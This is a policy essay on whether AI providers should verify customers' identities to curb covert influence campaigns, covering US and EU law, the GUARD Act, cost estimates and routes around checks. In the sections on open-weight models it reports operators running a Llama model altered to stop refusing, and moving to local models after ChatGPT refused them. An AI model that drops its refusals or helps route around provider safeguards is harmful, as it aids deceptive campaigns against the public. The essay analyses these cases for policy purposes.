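Linking conversations to names can harm users even if no one hacks the provider. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Neither order was aimed at the users. If OpenAI had held a copy of each user's passport, a broader order or a careless disclosure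 could have attached a legal name to someone's medical questions or half-written political arguments. Identity checks add less risk for a company that already pays by card than for someone who uses a free chatbot with only an email address.

No study seems to have measured how far identity checks deter AI customers, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by nearly 30 percent after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013, although reading them remained legal. Louisiana has a much milder measure, which lets adults prove their age to pornography sites through the state's digital driving licence app. Pornhub's owner said its traffic in the state fell by about 80 percent after it adopted the check, and that people moved to sites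 without one. The company opposes such laws, and people are more embarrassed about pornography than about leaflets. Still, many people evidently avoid a check even when it is designed to reveal little.

Exclusion affects fewer people, but it denies them access entirely. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that nearly 21 million adult American citizens had no current driving licence and that about 2.6 million had no government photo identification at all. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people worldwide have no official identification. Checking only businesses would avoid most of this problem but create a smaller one for unregistered groups, such as a residents' association fighting a motorway. The law would have to let a member vouch for such a group.

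### Anonymous leaflets and bank records in American law

American constitutional law protects anonymous political speech strongly and bank records weakly. A KYC duty for AI models has something in common with both.

The leading case on anonymity is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only by "concerned parents and tax payers". According to the FEC, the federal election finance regulator, she kept distributing them after learning that Ohio required a name and address on such leaflets, and the state fined her $100. She died before the case ended, and her executor took it to the Supreme Court and won.

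In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), the Court held that freedom of speech includes an author's decision to remain anonymous. Because Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets burdened core political speech, it had to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio wanted to inform voters, but the Court thought the name of a private citizen unknown to the reader added little. Ohio also wanted to prevent fraud and libel, but it already had laws against false campaign statements, and the ban covered truthful leaflets too. Scalia objected in dissent that every state except California had a similar law.

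In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirement that banks keep records of their customers' transactions. The American Civil Liberties Union, a bank customer, had argued that the records would expose its members and so violate the freedom of association. The Court called that claim premature because the government had not yet asked for the records. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in the records a bank holds about them, so investigators could obtain them without a search warrant. The Court limited that reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a phone company's long-term records of a customer's location, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. A customer's prompts to an AI model arguably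 reveal more than location records do.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is the newest precedent and the one most helpful to a government. It upheld a Texas law requiring websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but need not be the least restrictive option. The majority reasoned that Texas was regulating speech that is unprotected when minors receive it, and that the law burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that having to give a website personal information, which it might sell or lose to hackers, deters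 adults from lawful speech.

EFF reads the decision as applying only to certain sexual material, but the Congressional Research Service is less sure. On a broad reading, a law aimed at any unprotected speech, such as fraud, might get the same lenient test even if it incidentally burdened protected speech. A government defending a KYC duty would therefore want to describe covert campaigns as fraud. That description would fit most of them poorly, because they take nobody's money and often contain no statement that a court could call defamatory.

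### Is a model more like a printer or a bank?

The first argument for treating the provider like a bank is that a KYC duty would give the customer's name to a company but leave the customer free to publish unsigned. Ohio, by contrast, required McIntyre's name on the leaflet, where her neighbours and the school board could read it. The *McIntyre* opinion itself treated reports of campaign spending to an election agency as less intrusive than a name on a leaflet. Most customers also use models for non-political work, just as most people use bank accounts to pay rent.

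But McIntyre had paid a professional printer to copy her leaflet. A law that made every printer verify customers' identities, ask who they were working for and report suspicious leaflets would look much like the English press licensing that the Court has cited as a reason for protecting anonymity. An AI model is also more involved in the writing than a printer. It receives the drafts and the arguments the author left out, whereas a bank gets an amount, a date and a payee.

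A disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the names stay confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities privately tell the state who their largest donors were. The state wanted the lists to detect fraud, but it rarely used them to start an investigation and could have asked for them once it suspected a charity. It had also accidentally published nearly 2,000 of the filings on its website. A legislature that wants every bulk customer of an AI model to name its client should expect the same objection, and should have evidence that collecting the names in advance achieves something that a later request would not.

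American courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its subject. A duty triggered by political persuasion would reach fewer people than one triggered by bulk access, but it would be easier to challenge because officials would have to read the text to know whether the law applied. A trigger based on the service would cover more people than necessary but be safer in court. A legislature still could not go too far in singling out writing tools. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it fell on newspapers in particular.

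Foreign operators working from abroad generally have no First Amendment rights of their own, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking Americans too.

On balance, a registered company that buys bulk access looks more like a bank customer, provided its identity is checked before anyone examines what it writes. A chatbot subscriber who must show a passport because she asked for a leaflet about a school tax is in nearly the same position as McIntyre. American courts do not appear to have decided either kind of case.

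### European limits on what a provider may collect

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. A provider that checks identities voluntarily would probably rely on its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, which it must weigh against the customer's rights. If a statute required the check, the basis would be a legal obligation, and the statute would have to be proportionate to its aim. Consent is a poor basis in either case, because a customer who must agree in order to get the service has little choice.

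The GDPR's rule of data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. For bulk access, a company's registration number and the name of one responsible person seem easy to justify, but keeping a selfie after the identity check does not. The GDPR also gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions and to biometric data used to identify someone. Providers would therefore need a further justification, such as a substantial public interest set out in law, to search named customers' prompts for political persuasion or to match a customer's face to a passport.

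The closest European precedent is *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a law requiring phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who buys a prepaid SIM card. The Court considered the interference with privacy limited because the records contained nothing about calls. An AI provider could similarly keep identity records separate from customers' prompts, but it could no longer rely on the precedent once it linked the two.

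In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, because this access intruded on the owners' privacy more than fighting money laundering required. An independent body that received a sponsor's name therefore could not assume it was free to publish the name.

Because most of the large providers are American, collecting customers' identities also creates a political problem abroad. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reported that French AI experts had warned their president that the proposed American identity rule for cloud customers put privacy and trade secrets at risk. Europeans were also wary of a 2018 American law that makes it easier for American courts to obtain data held on servers abroad. The same worry would apply to a register of European campaigners held by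 a provider in San Francisco.

### The GUARD Act

The current American dispute over identity checks for AI concerns children rather than propaganda. The original version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), which IBTimes UK described, would have required almost all chatbots to verify the age of every user. The version the Judiciary Committee approved in April 2026 limits the age checks to "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for instance by expressing affection or presenting themselves as a persistent character.

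Companies offering such chatbots would have to freeze existing accounts until users proved they were adults, block minors, and repeat the check periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough. Acceptable evidence would include an identity document, or age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system if that information is based on a document. Companies could collect only the data they needed, could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary, and could not share it with anyone. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original bill. The bill would also make it an offence to knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that expose minors to sexual material or push them towards suicide or violence.

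Supporters point to children who died or hurt themselves after talking to chatbots. Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that parents of such children watched the committee's unanimous vote. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation argues in Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* that the harm is already happening and that companies have had their chance to earn trust.

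EFF acknowledges that the narrower bill answers some of its broadest criticisms, but still opposes it. It says that the permitted methods all lead back to a real identity, that millions of people lack the necessary documents or accounts, and that a customer service bot that responds kindly to an angry customer might count as a companion. The high penalties may lead small developers to exclude young people. The trade group NetChoice said in IBTimes UK that the stored documents would become "honeypots" for hackers. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media and prefers parental controls.

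The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11 and appears not to have had a floor vote. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes rival House and Senate packages that also deal with chatbots. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in November that senators hoped to pass a child safety measure in the annual defence bill, but that measure concerns lawsuits by victims of sexual exploitation. If Congress does not pass the GUARD Act before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

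A KYC law could borrow the bill's limits on collecting and keeping data, but not its ban on sharing, because investigators would need the provider to disclose customers' names. The bill's age checks would do little against covert campaigns, because nearly all their operators are adults.

### How many people to check for each operator found

The simplest way to reduce all four burdens is to check fewer people. The example below uses invented figures to show how much this would reduce them and what would be lost.

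Suppose again that a provider has 100 million accounts, each belonging to a different person, and that covert operators run 1,000 of them. Monitoring and human review together find 810 of the operators and leave about 1,000 innocent customers under suspicion. The provider finds the same 810 operators under any identity scheme, but the schemes differ in how many of those operators have a verified name on file.

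Under a universal check, every customer must verify. Under a tiered check, suppose that 2 million accounts, including those of 600 operators, have bulk access or similar services and must verify in advance. Everyone else verifies only if reviewers still suspect them. Suppose also that half of the operators asked at that stage disappear, while all the innocent customers comply. The last scheme asks customers to verify only at that stage.

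| Scheme | People verified | Operators found with a verified name | People verified per named operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 100,000,000 | 810 | about 123,000 |
| Tiered | about 2,001,000 | 648 | about 3,100 |
| Only after suspicion | about 1,400 | 405 | about 3.5 |

The averages make the universal check look better than it is. Moving from the tiered scheme to the universal one adds 162 names and 98 million checks, or about 605,000 checks for each extra name. Moving from suspicion alone to the tiered scheme adds only about 8,200 checks for each extra name, and most of those would fall on businesses that already give their details to suppliers.

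The example favours the narrower schemes by leaving out operators whom a universal check would deter from signing up. It also assumes that the verified names are useful, but an operator can use somebody else's identity documents, so this assumption favours the universal scheme. Correcting either bias is unlikely to close a gap of this size.

### Holding less and disclosing less

A legislature could also keep customers' names separate from their conversations by having an outside company verify each customer and send the provider only a code. If the same person always received the same code, the provider could keep out banned customers and recognise when one person owned several accounts, without knowing who that person was. Anthropic already uses an outside company to hold customers' identity images, though that alone does not prevent the provider from learning the name. However, one verification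 company may serve many providers, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, which verified identities for companies including TikTok and X, had been available online for more than a year.

Short retention would limit the damage from such a failure. The verifier could delete the document and selfie within days and keep only the name, the date of the check and a coded version of the document number. The coding would need a secret key, since a hacker could otherwise try every possible passport number until one matched. Deleting the name too would protect the customer better but would leave nothing to disclose if investigators uncovered a campaign a year later. Keeping the name while the account is open and for about a year afterwards seems a fair compromise. Banks keep identity records for five years, but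 partly because criminal cases take that long.

Once a provider has collected a customer's identity, requiring a court order to disclose it helps protect the customer's anonymity. American courts already have tests for deciding when to unmask anonymous internet users in lawsuits. Under *Dendrite v. Doe*, a New Jersey decision from 2001, the person suing must try to notify the anonymous speaker, specify the offending statements and produce evidence for the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. Know-your-customer rules should require judicial approval for disclosure. In 2017 American customs officials used a summons that needed no judge's approval to demand the name behind a Twitter account critical of the administration's immigration policy. They withdrew it the day after Twitter sued.

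An ordinary warrant may be unavailable for a covert campaign because the campaign may not be a crime. A KYC law would therefore have to create its own court order, which a judge could grant on good evidence that an account had supplied a campaign that both used fake personas and hid its sponsor. Until a judge grants the order, the independent body that receives reports could work from the code.

### Proving something without giving a name

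Cryptography can reduce what the provider learns about a customer. A government or other trusted issuer signs facts about a person, such as name and date of birth, and the person stores them in a digital wallet on a phone. EU countries are due to offer such wallets by the end of 2026, and the law requiring them lets people disclose one fact without the others.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a user prove to the provider that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For an age check, the user's wallet would prove that it holds a set of facts validly signed by the issuer, including a birth date at least 18 years ago. The provider would check the proof with the issuer's public key, without seeing the facts or the signature. This would suit the GUARD Act well, but it reveals too little for KYC, because a banned operator could prove their age again and open a new account.

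Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential in *Personhood Credentials* (2024) that shows an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person only one credential. When the person joins a service, the credential combines a secret number with the service's name to produce a code. The person always gets the same code at that service and an unrelated code at any other, so a provider could ban the code to stop the person from rejoining with the same credential. If each account required a different code, the Bangladeshi operator who used 29 Claude accounts would have needed 29 people's credentials or credentials from 29 issuers.

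Giving each provider a different code for the same person protects privacy, but it also prevents providers from matching their records of that person. OpenAI's warning led Anthropic to the operator of the Kenyan posts, and a code that worked only at OpenAI would not have helped in that search. A law could require all AI providers to use the same code for each person, but they could then track a customer across companies.

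| Remedy | Keeps a banned person out | Lets investigators obtain a name | Shows who pays the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity holder | Yes, with a stable code | Yes, from the holder | No |
| Early deletion of documents | Yes, if the code remains | Yes, while the name remains | No |
| Court-ordered unmasking | No effect | Yes | Only if the order also covers payment records |
| Wallet proof of age | No | No | No |
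| Wallet proof of name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, at that service | No | No |

The last column is nearly empty because a credential can prove only what an issuer has signed, and issuers don't sign facts about a person's clients. Every researcher at the Social Research Center could have obtained a personhood credential honestly. The European Commission has proposed a wallet for businesses, which could prove that a company exists and that an employee is authorized to act for it, but not who its clients are. A bank could in principle sign a statement about the sources of a contractor's income, and the contractor could then prove, without naming its clients, that no foreign government had paid it. Until somebody issues such statements, the provider has to ask who the client is and decide whether to believe the answer.

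## Open-weight models and other routes around the check

The checks described so far all happen at companies that run models for customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine, where nobody asks for a name or keeps a log. People who prefer a hosted model can still lie about who or where they are.

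Critics of a KYC duty on model providers can therefore argue that it would only displace campaigns. The argument has four premises:

1. Downloadable models persuade well enough for a campaign.
2. Operators are able to run them.
3. Running them costs little.
4. Operators who meet an identity check will switch to them, and their campaigns will lose nothing by it.

If all four are true, the duty moves campaigns without reducing them. Good evidence shows that operators can run adequate models cheaply, but it is much less certain that they would all switch, or that they would lose nothing by switching.

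### What a laptop can write

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether a propaganda operation could run entirely on ordinary hardware. Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, gave four small models eight political personas, such as a sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic moderate. Each model commented in character on 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. It answered the original post in one condition and argued with the comment that had changed the poster's mind in the other.

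The models wrote 11,520 replies and never refused. Their median score for matching a persona's style, tone and politics was above 4 out of 5. The design of the persona mattered much more than the choice of model, which made little difference. Arguing with someone also made the models more extreme. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share of strongly partisan replies rose from 42–64 percent, depending on the model, to 69–85 percent.

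No human rated the models' output in Olejnik's study, and he did not measure persuasion. The judge was another copy of Qwen3, one of the four models tested. At most a quarter of the direct replies came close to the 300 characters he wanted. The study shows that a laptop can generate in-character arguments indefinitely. Evidence that such text can change minds comes from other work, chiefly by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose small Llama model, trained for persuasion, matched a commercial model from 2024.

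Larger open-weight models are closer to the best commercial ones. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. It had earlier estimated three months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyberattack skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

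None of these benchmarks measures persuasion, which depends on prompts and post-training at least as much as on general ability. Even a ten-month lag would put today's open models level with commercial models from early 2026, later than any that Chen and colleagues tested. But the leading open models are far too big to run on a laptop, so an operator has to buy or rent servers, or pay a company that hosts the model.

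### Operators who already run their own models

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news sites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future counted more than 300 sites that the network had set up that year, posing as local newspapers, political movements and fact-checkers. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The GRU reportedly helped pay for his AI servers.

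Those servers probably run a small Llama 3 model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. It is closely related to the model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained. The evidence is circumstantial but consistent. One article on a fake American site included text from the model that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, and Dougan showed French television a script for running models locally.

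Self-hosting had drawbacks. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop published articles in which the model asked for clarification instead of writing the news. Recorded Future thinks self-hosted models make such revealing mistakes more likely. Dougan complained in January 2025 that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". But poor text did not hold the network back much. Its stories routinely reached Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale because sympathetic influencers passed them on.

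OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the clearest published case of displacement. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. The plan included fake emails from foreign residents and social media complaints about the cost of living. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

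Other reports the user uploaded described a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". One province had 300 operators, and the whole effort used thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forged documents and false complaints meant to get dissidents' accounts suspended. The user said teams had experimented with Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this.

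The campaign against Takaichi went ahead, but hardly anyone saw it. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. A better plan from ChatGPT might have helped, but it would not have kept those accounts online. The case also involved a refusal rather than an identity check, and a provider can still watch a customer whose request it has refused.

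### The price of a million comments

Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that language models would lower the cost of expensive tactics such as writing personalised messages. The rough calculation below shows how cheap this writing has become, using assumed prices and speeds roughly in line with those for small models in 2025.

Suppose a campaign needs a million comments of about 300 characters each. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and each comment is about 80 tokens long. For each one, the model also has to read about 500 tokens, including its instructions and the post it is replying to. The whole job therefore means reading about 500 million tokens and writing about 80 million.

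Reading 500 million tokens and writing 80 million would cost $900 on a hosted model that charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. A rented AI chip that reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 2,000 would take 25 hours, which costs $75 at $3 an hour. A laptop that reads 1,000 tokens a second and writes 50 would take about 24 days and use about $12 of electricity.

| Route | Time | Cost |
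|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, at 50 requests a minute | 14 days | $900 |
| Rented chip | 25 hours | $75 |
| Laptop already owned | 24 days | $12 |
| One person checking each comment for ten seconds, at $5 an hour | 2,778 hours | $13,900 |

The first three rows hardly matter compared with the last, because anyone who has the comments read before posting will spend far more on the reader than on the model. The accounts also cost money. OpenAI describes an operation in Argentina, run partly by a contractor in Pakistan, whose instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, posting a million comments in a year would take 137 accounts.

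The low cost of local models therefore supports the displacement argument less than it seems to. An operator whom a hosted provider turns away can afford to switch, but saving $800 gives other operators little reason to leave. This is particularly true of groups planning expensive campaigns. A Russian proposal in the same OpenAI report put the cost of its most ambitious African campaign at up to $600,000 a year.

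### Why some operators stay with ChatGPT

Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) that malicious users would be running their models locally within a year, and that providers would then be unable to observe them. Olejnik likewise warned in *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), an article for King's College London, against expecting serious operators to appear in providers' reports.

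Many influence operators used hosted models anyway. In 2026 these included three Iranian propaganda institutions and an operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI found that Russian accounts were still using ChatGPT in August to promote the Burke Institute. The two Chinese groups from June are the hardest for the displacement argument to explain. They used ChatGPT to complain about American AI, even though Chinese open-weight models were free to them and their country's security services favoured such models. OpenAI called this ironic and could not determine why they did it.

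These cases disprove the claim that every serious operator will switch to local models, but they don't show how many already have, because a provider sees only the operators who stay. The published reports might look much the same even if nine in ten had left.

Convenience is probably part of the explanation. One of the June groups asked ChatGPT for comments, pictures, code to automate logins and help tidying lists of usernames. A single subscription covered work that would otherwise have needed several programs and someone to maintain them. Language may matter too. The Iranian institutions produced material in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English. Small models tend to be weaker in languages with less training text, though CopyCop has launched sites in Turkish and Swahili.

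Another advantage is the software around the model. The Turkish company in Malaysia built its dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the network aligned with the Iranian opposition shared an AI agent that kept long-term notes on approved sources and banned words. This advantage may be shrinking, since Anthropic found that some of DeepSeek's customers were already trying to use DeepSeek's models through Claude Code.

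Operators can use different models for different tasks. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the groups that OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plan. The returning Russian marketing company split a video script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT turn each into a prompt, apparently for another company's video model. A check at one provider may therefore disrupt only one stage of a campaign.

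The campaign ran elsewhere, but the Chinese police user did the paperwork in ChatGPT, which is how OpenAI learned about the provincial teams and their tactics. If OpenAI had demanded a passport first, the user would probably have polished the reports with DeepSeek, and OpenAI would have learned nothing. Losing this kind of information is a better objection to universal identity checks than the displacement argument itself, but it has less force against a tiered check, which leaves ordinary chatbot subscribers alone until their use looks suspicious.

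Operators with servers, technical staff and a reason to fear exposure, mostly states, are the most likely to switch to open-weight models. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, acknowledges that larger models persuade better but thinks the risk of detection may still push professionals towards smaller ones. A marketing firm with ordinary clients has less to hide and more use for a good commercial model, so it may well keep using one and lie about its purpose.

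### Bought accounts, resellers and providers abroad

An operator can also get past the check while still using a hosted model, usually by hiding their location, using an account someone else opened, buying through a reseller, or choosing a provider in a country that doesn't require the check. Anthropic saw influence operators use VPNs, outside location-masking services, foreign phone numbers and rotating accounts.

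The best evidence of how well account controls hold up against a well-funded opponent comes from a different kind of abuse, unauthorized distillation. Distillation is a standard technique for training one model on another's answers, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for it without permission and does not offer Claude in China. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude, mostly through networks of accounts under false identities. The attributions are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it named.

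Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly three million requests a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Another company, Zhipu, ran a ten-day campaign with only 273 accounts.

Bans and ordinary sign-up controls do not stop an opponent who can replace thousands of accounts. Their failure does not show that document checks would fail as badly, because Anthropic generally asks for documents only after it detects signs of abuse. It bans accounts that fail the check, but has not said how many fake accounts passed.

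Identity checks would also cost distillers far more than propagandists, who need far fewer accounts. Three million requests a day from 3,500 accounts is about 860 per account. The 100 fake personas in the earlier example need about 1,000 requests a day, so two such accounts would be enough. If a verified account cost $100 on the black market (an invented price), replacing Alibaba's banned pool would cost about $500,000, while the propagandist would pay $200. The check would be a real burden for someone like the Bangladeshi operator, whose 29 accounts would cost $2,900, but it would have little effect on a state.

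Resellers are a more serious weakness. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company MiniMax used a shell company with no visible link to itself to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations for training. A law that relies on resellers to identify their customers fails if the reseller itself is hiding something. Asking who owns the reseller, as banks ask about their customers, would achieve more here than checking passports, and a provider should have to do so before it lets anyone resell its model.

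Even an accurate account name may reveal little about the person typing. Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers thought they were using Kimi. An operator who chose a Chinese service to avoid American monitoring could therefore still have been subject to it.

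Providers abroad are harder to deal with, because any hosting company can offer an open-weight model. Banking partly addresses the same problem through FATF, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with more suspicion. AI has no equivalent body, and American providers have no leverage over a customer who moves to a foreign one, because the customer no longer needs anything from them.

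### Other places to put the duty

A campaign needs more than a model, so a legislature could place duties on other businesses that it depends on. The table compares five.

| Who carries the duty | What it would catch | What would escape | Cost to open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that host open-weight models | Operators without their own hardware, or who want the largest models | Private machines and foreign hosts | Low, if only bulk users identify themselves |
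| Cloud providers | Named renters of servers, including servers for fake news sites | Short rentals that look like student projects | Moderate, if the check covers small rentals |
| Publishers of weights | Careless operators who download under their own names | Anyone with a copy from someone else | High |
| Social platforms | Coordinated accounts, whichever model wrote the posts | Planted articles, radio and public events | Low |
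| Payment services | Contractors' fees and advertising purchases | Salaried government staff | Almost none |

Companies that host open-weight models for customers are the easiest to include in a know-your-customer duty, because they offer the same service as OpenAI, except that somebody else trained the model. If the duty covered only developers, an operator whom OpenAI had rejected could buy access to a leading open model the same day. A university researcher who needed bulk access would have to give a name and an institution. This is a small burden, but the requirement would exclude some people who work anonymously for good reasons.

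Requiring publishers to identify downloaders would do the most harm for the least benefit. The publisher could require a name before each download, but anyone who had the file could pass it on. CopyCop probably uses an altered version of an open-weight model that a third party posted publicly. Olejnik thinks blanket bans are unlikely to work once a model's weights are public, and a register of downloads would have the same problem.

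Restricting open models would damage the research that a persuasion law depends on. Hackenburg and colleagues and Dalmiere and colleagues both trained open models to find out what makes AI persuasive. They would have had less freedom to do this with a commercial model. Olejnik used a local model as his judge partly because hosted models can change or disappear, as a preview version of GPT-4.5 did in July 2025. Researchers need to keep a copy of the model to repeat the experiment. A registration form would not stop an established university, but a ban on sharing copies would make it harder for other teams to check its results.

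Cloud providers can't easily tell when a customer is using rented chips to generate persuasive text. In the example above, one chip wrote a million comments in 25 hours. To catch that job, a cloud company would have to identify everyone who rents a single chip for a day and ask what they are using it for.

Hosting companies are better placed to identify the people behind fake websites, which have to stay online where readers can find them. Recorded Future concluded that 35 of CopyCop's American-themed sites, all registered on the same day, almost certainly shared one internet address belonging to Akamai, a large American hosting company. A verified name for the customer using that address would have been more useful than a list of everyone who had downloaded Llama. But the customer could have used a front, and CopyCop kept other sites on a server in Russia.

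Social platforms control access to an audience, which is what a campaign needs most. In the Russian operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food", one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. Since the same prompt produced both tweets, the difference in views almost certainly came from the accounts.

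*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 artificial users. A post cannot change anyone's opinion until the simulated platform shows it to someone. This is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding, but it correctly reflects that even an operator with a perfect local model still needs a platform to show its posts to people.

Olejnik suggests that platforms look for such operators by keeping records of reply chains and timing, and checking them for bursts of near-simultaneous replies or personas whose views never change. He has not tested these signals on a real campaign, and many people also never change their minds online. Keeping more records of everyone's conversations would also carry privacy risks. But the method does not depend on which model wrote the text, and giving outside researchers access to some of the data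 would help research rather than restrict it.

Platforms would still miss campaigns that get their articles published by news sites. The operation in Argentina had Facebook pages with only a few hundred followers each, but regional news sites published some of its articles. Another Russian operation placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no trace of him. Any of the editors could have run the same searches before publishing.

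Payment services already identify their customers, so a duty on them would add little cost. They could look for contractors who receive money from abroad and spend it on advertisements or accounts, although a legitimate marketing agency's payments would look much the same. The 300 operators in the Chinese province would not stand out, because they presumably draw a government salary.

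## When existing law already holds a provider responsible

In the earlier example, a mining company secretly pays a communications firm to invent local residents who oppose a new mining tax. The firm reaches an American provider's model through a foreign reseller and asks for fifty comments from worried locals. The model writes them, including one from a retired driller who fears for his pension. This time, a reviewer at the provider reads the prompts in March, suspects that the residents are fake and writes a note saying so, but the provider keeps the reseller's account open for the rest of the year.

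Under the law as of December 2026, the provider would probably not owe anyone damages. American and European law contain several possible grounds for liability, but each fails here for a different reason, and no single statute protects the provider. Some of those reasons would no longer apply if the facts were slightly different.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main American safe harbour for online services. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, a defendant must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that somebody else provided that information. The defendant's knowledge generally doesn't matter, so a platform can learn that a post is defamatory,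 leave it up and still keep its immunity. The main exceptions are federal crimes and intellectual property.

The last condition is the hardest for a model provider to meet. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, and more than one party can be responsible for the same text.

The argument for immunity under Section 230 starts with the customer's request. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, point out that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the customer's purpose is lawful, and that its output depends on what the customer types. Courts have long protected neutral tools of that kind. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would continue to extend Section 230 as far as possible.

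On the other side, the model invented the driller. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect a poem or polemic written by AI. The Court decided the case without interpreting the statute, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it does not cover a chatbot's output. AI companies can reply that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build their sentences from words they have met before and can still commit libel.

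The second argument fits the statute better, at least for the driller. If the firm had written the comments itself and asked the model to correct the spelling, the information would plainly have come from someone other than the model's provider. Here the firm supplied a theme, and the model supplied the man, his career and his pension. Many requests, such as translating a comment or making it angrier, fall between these two cases.

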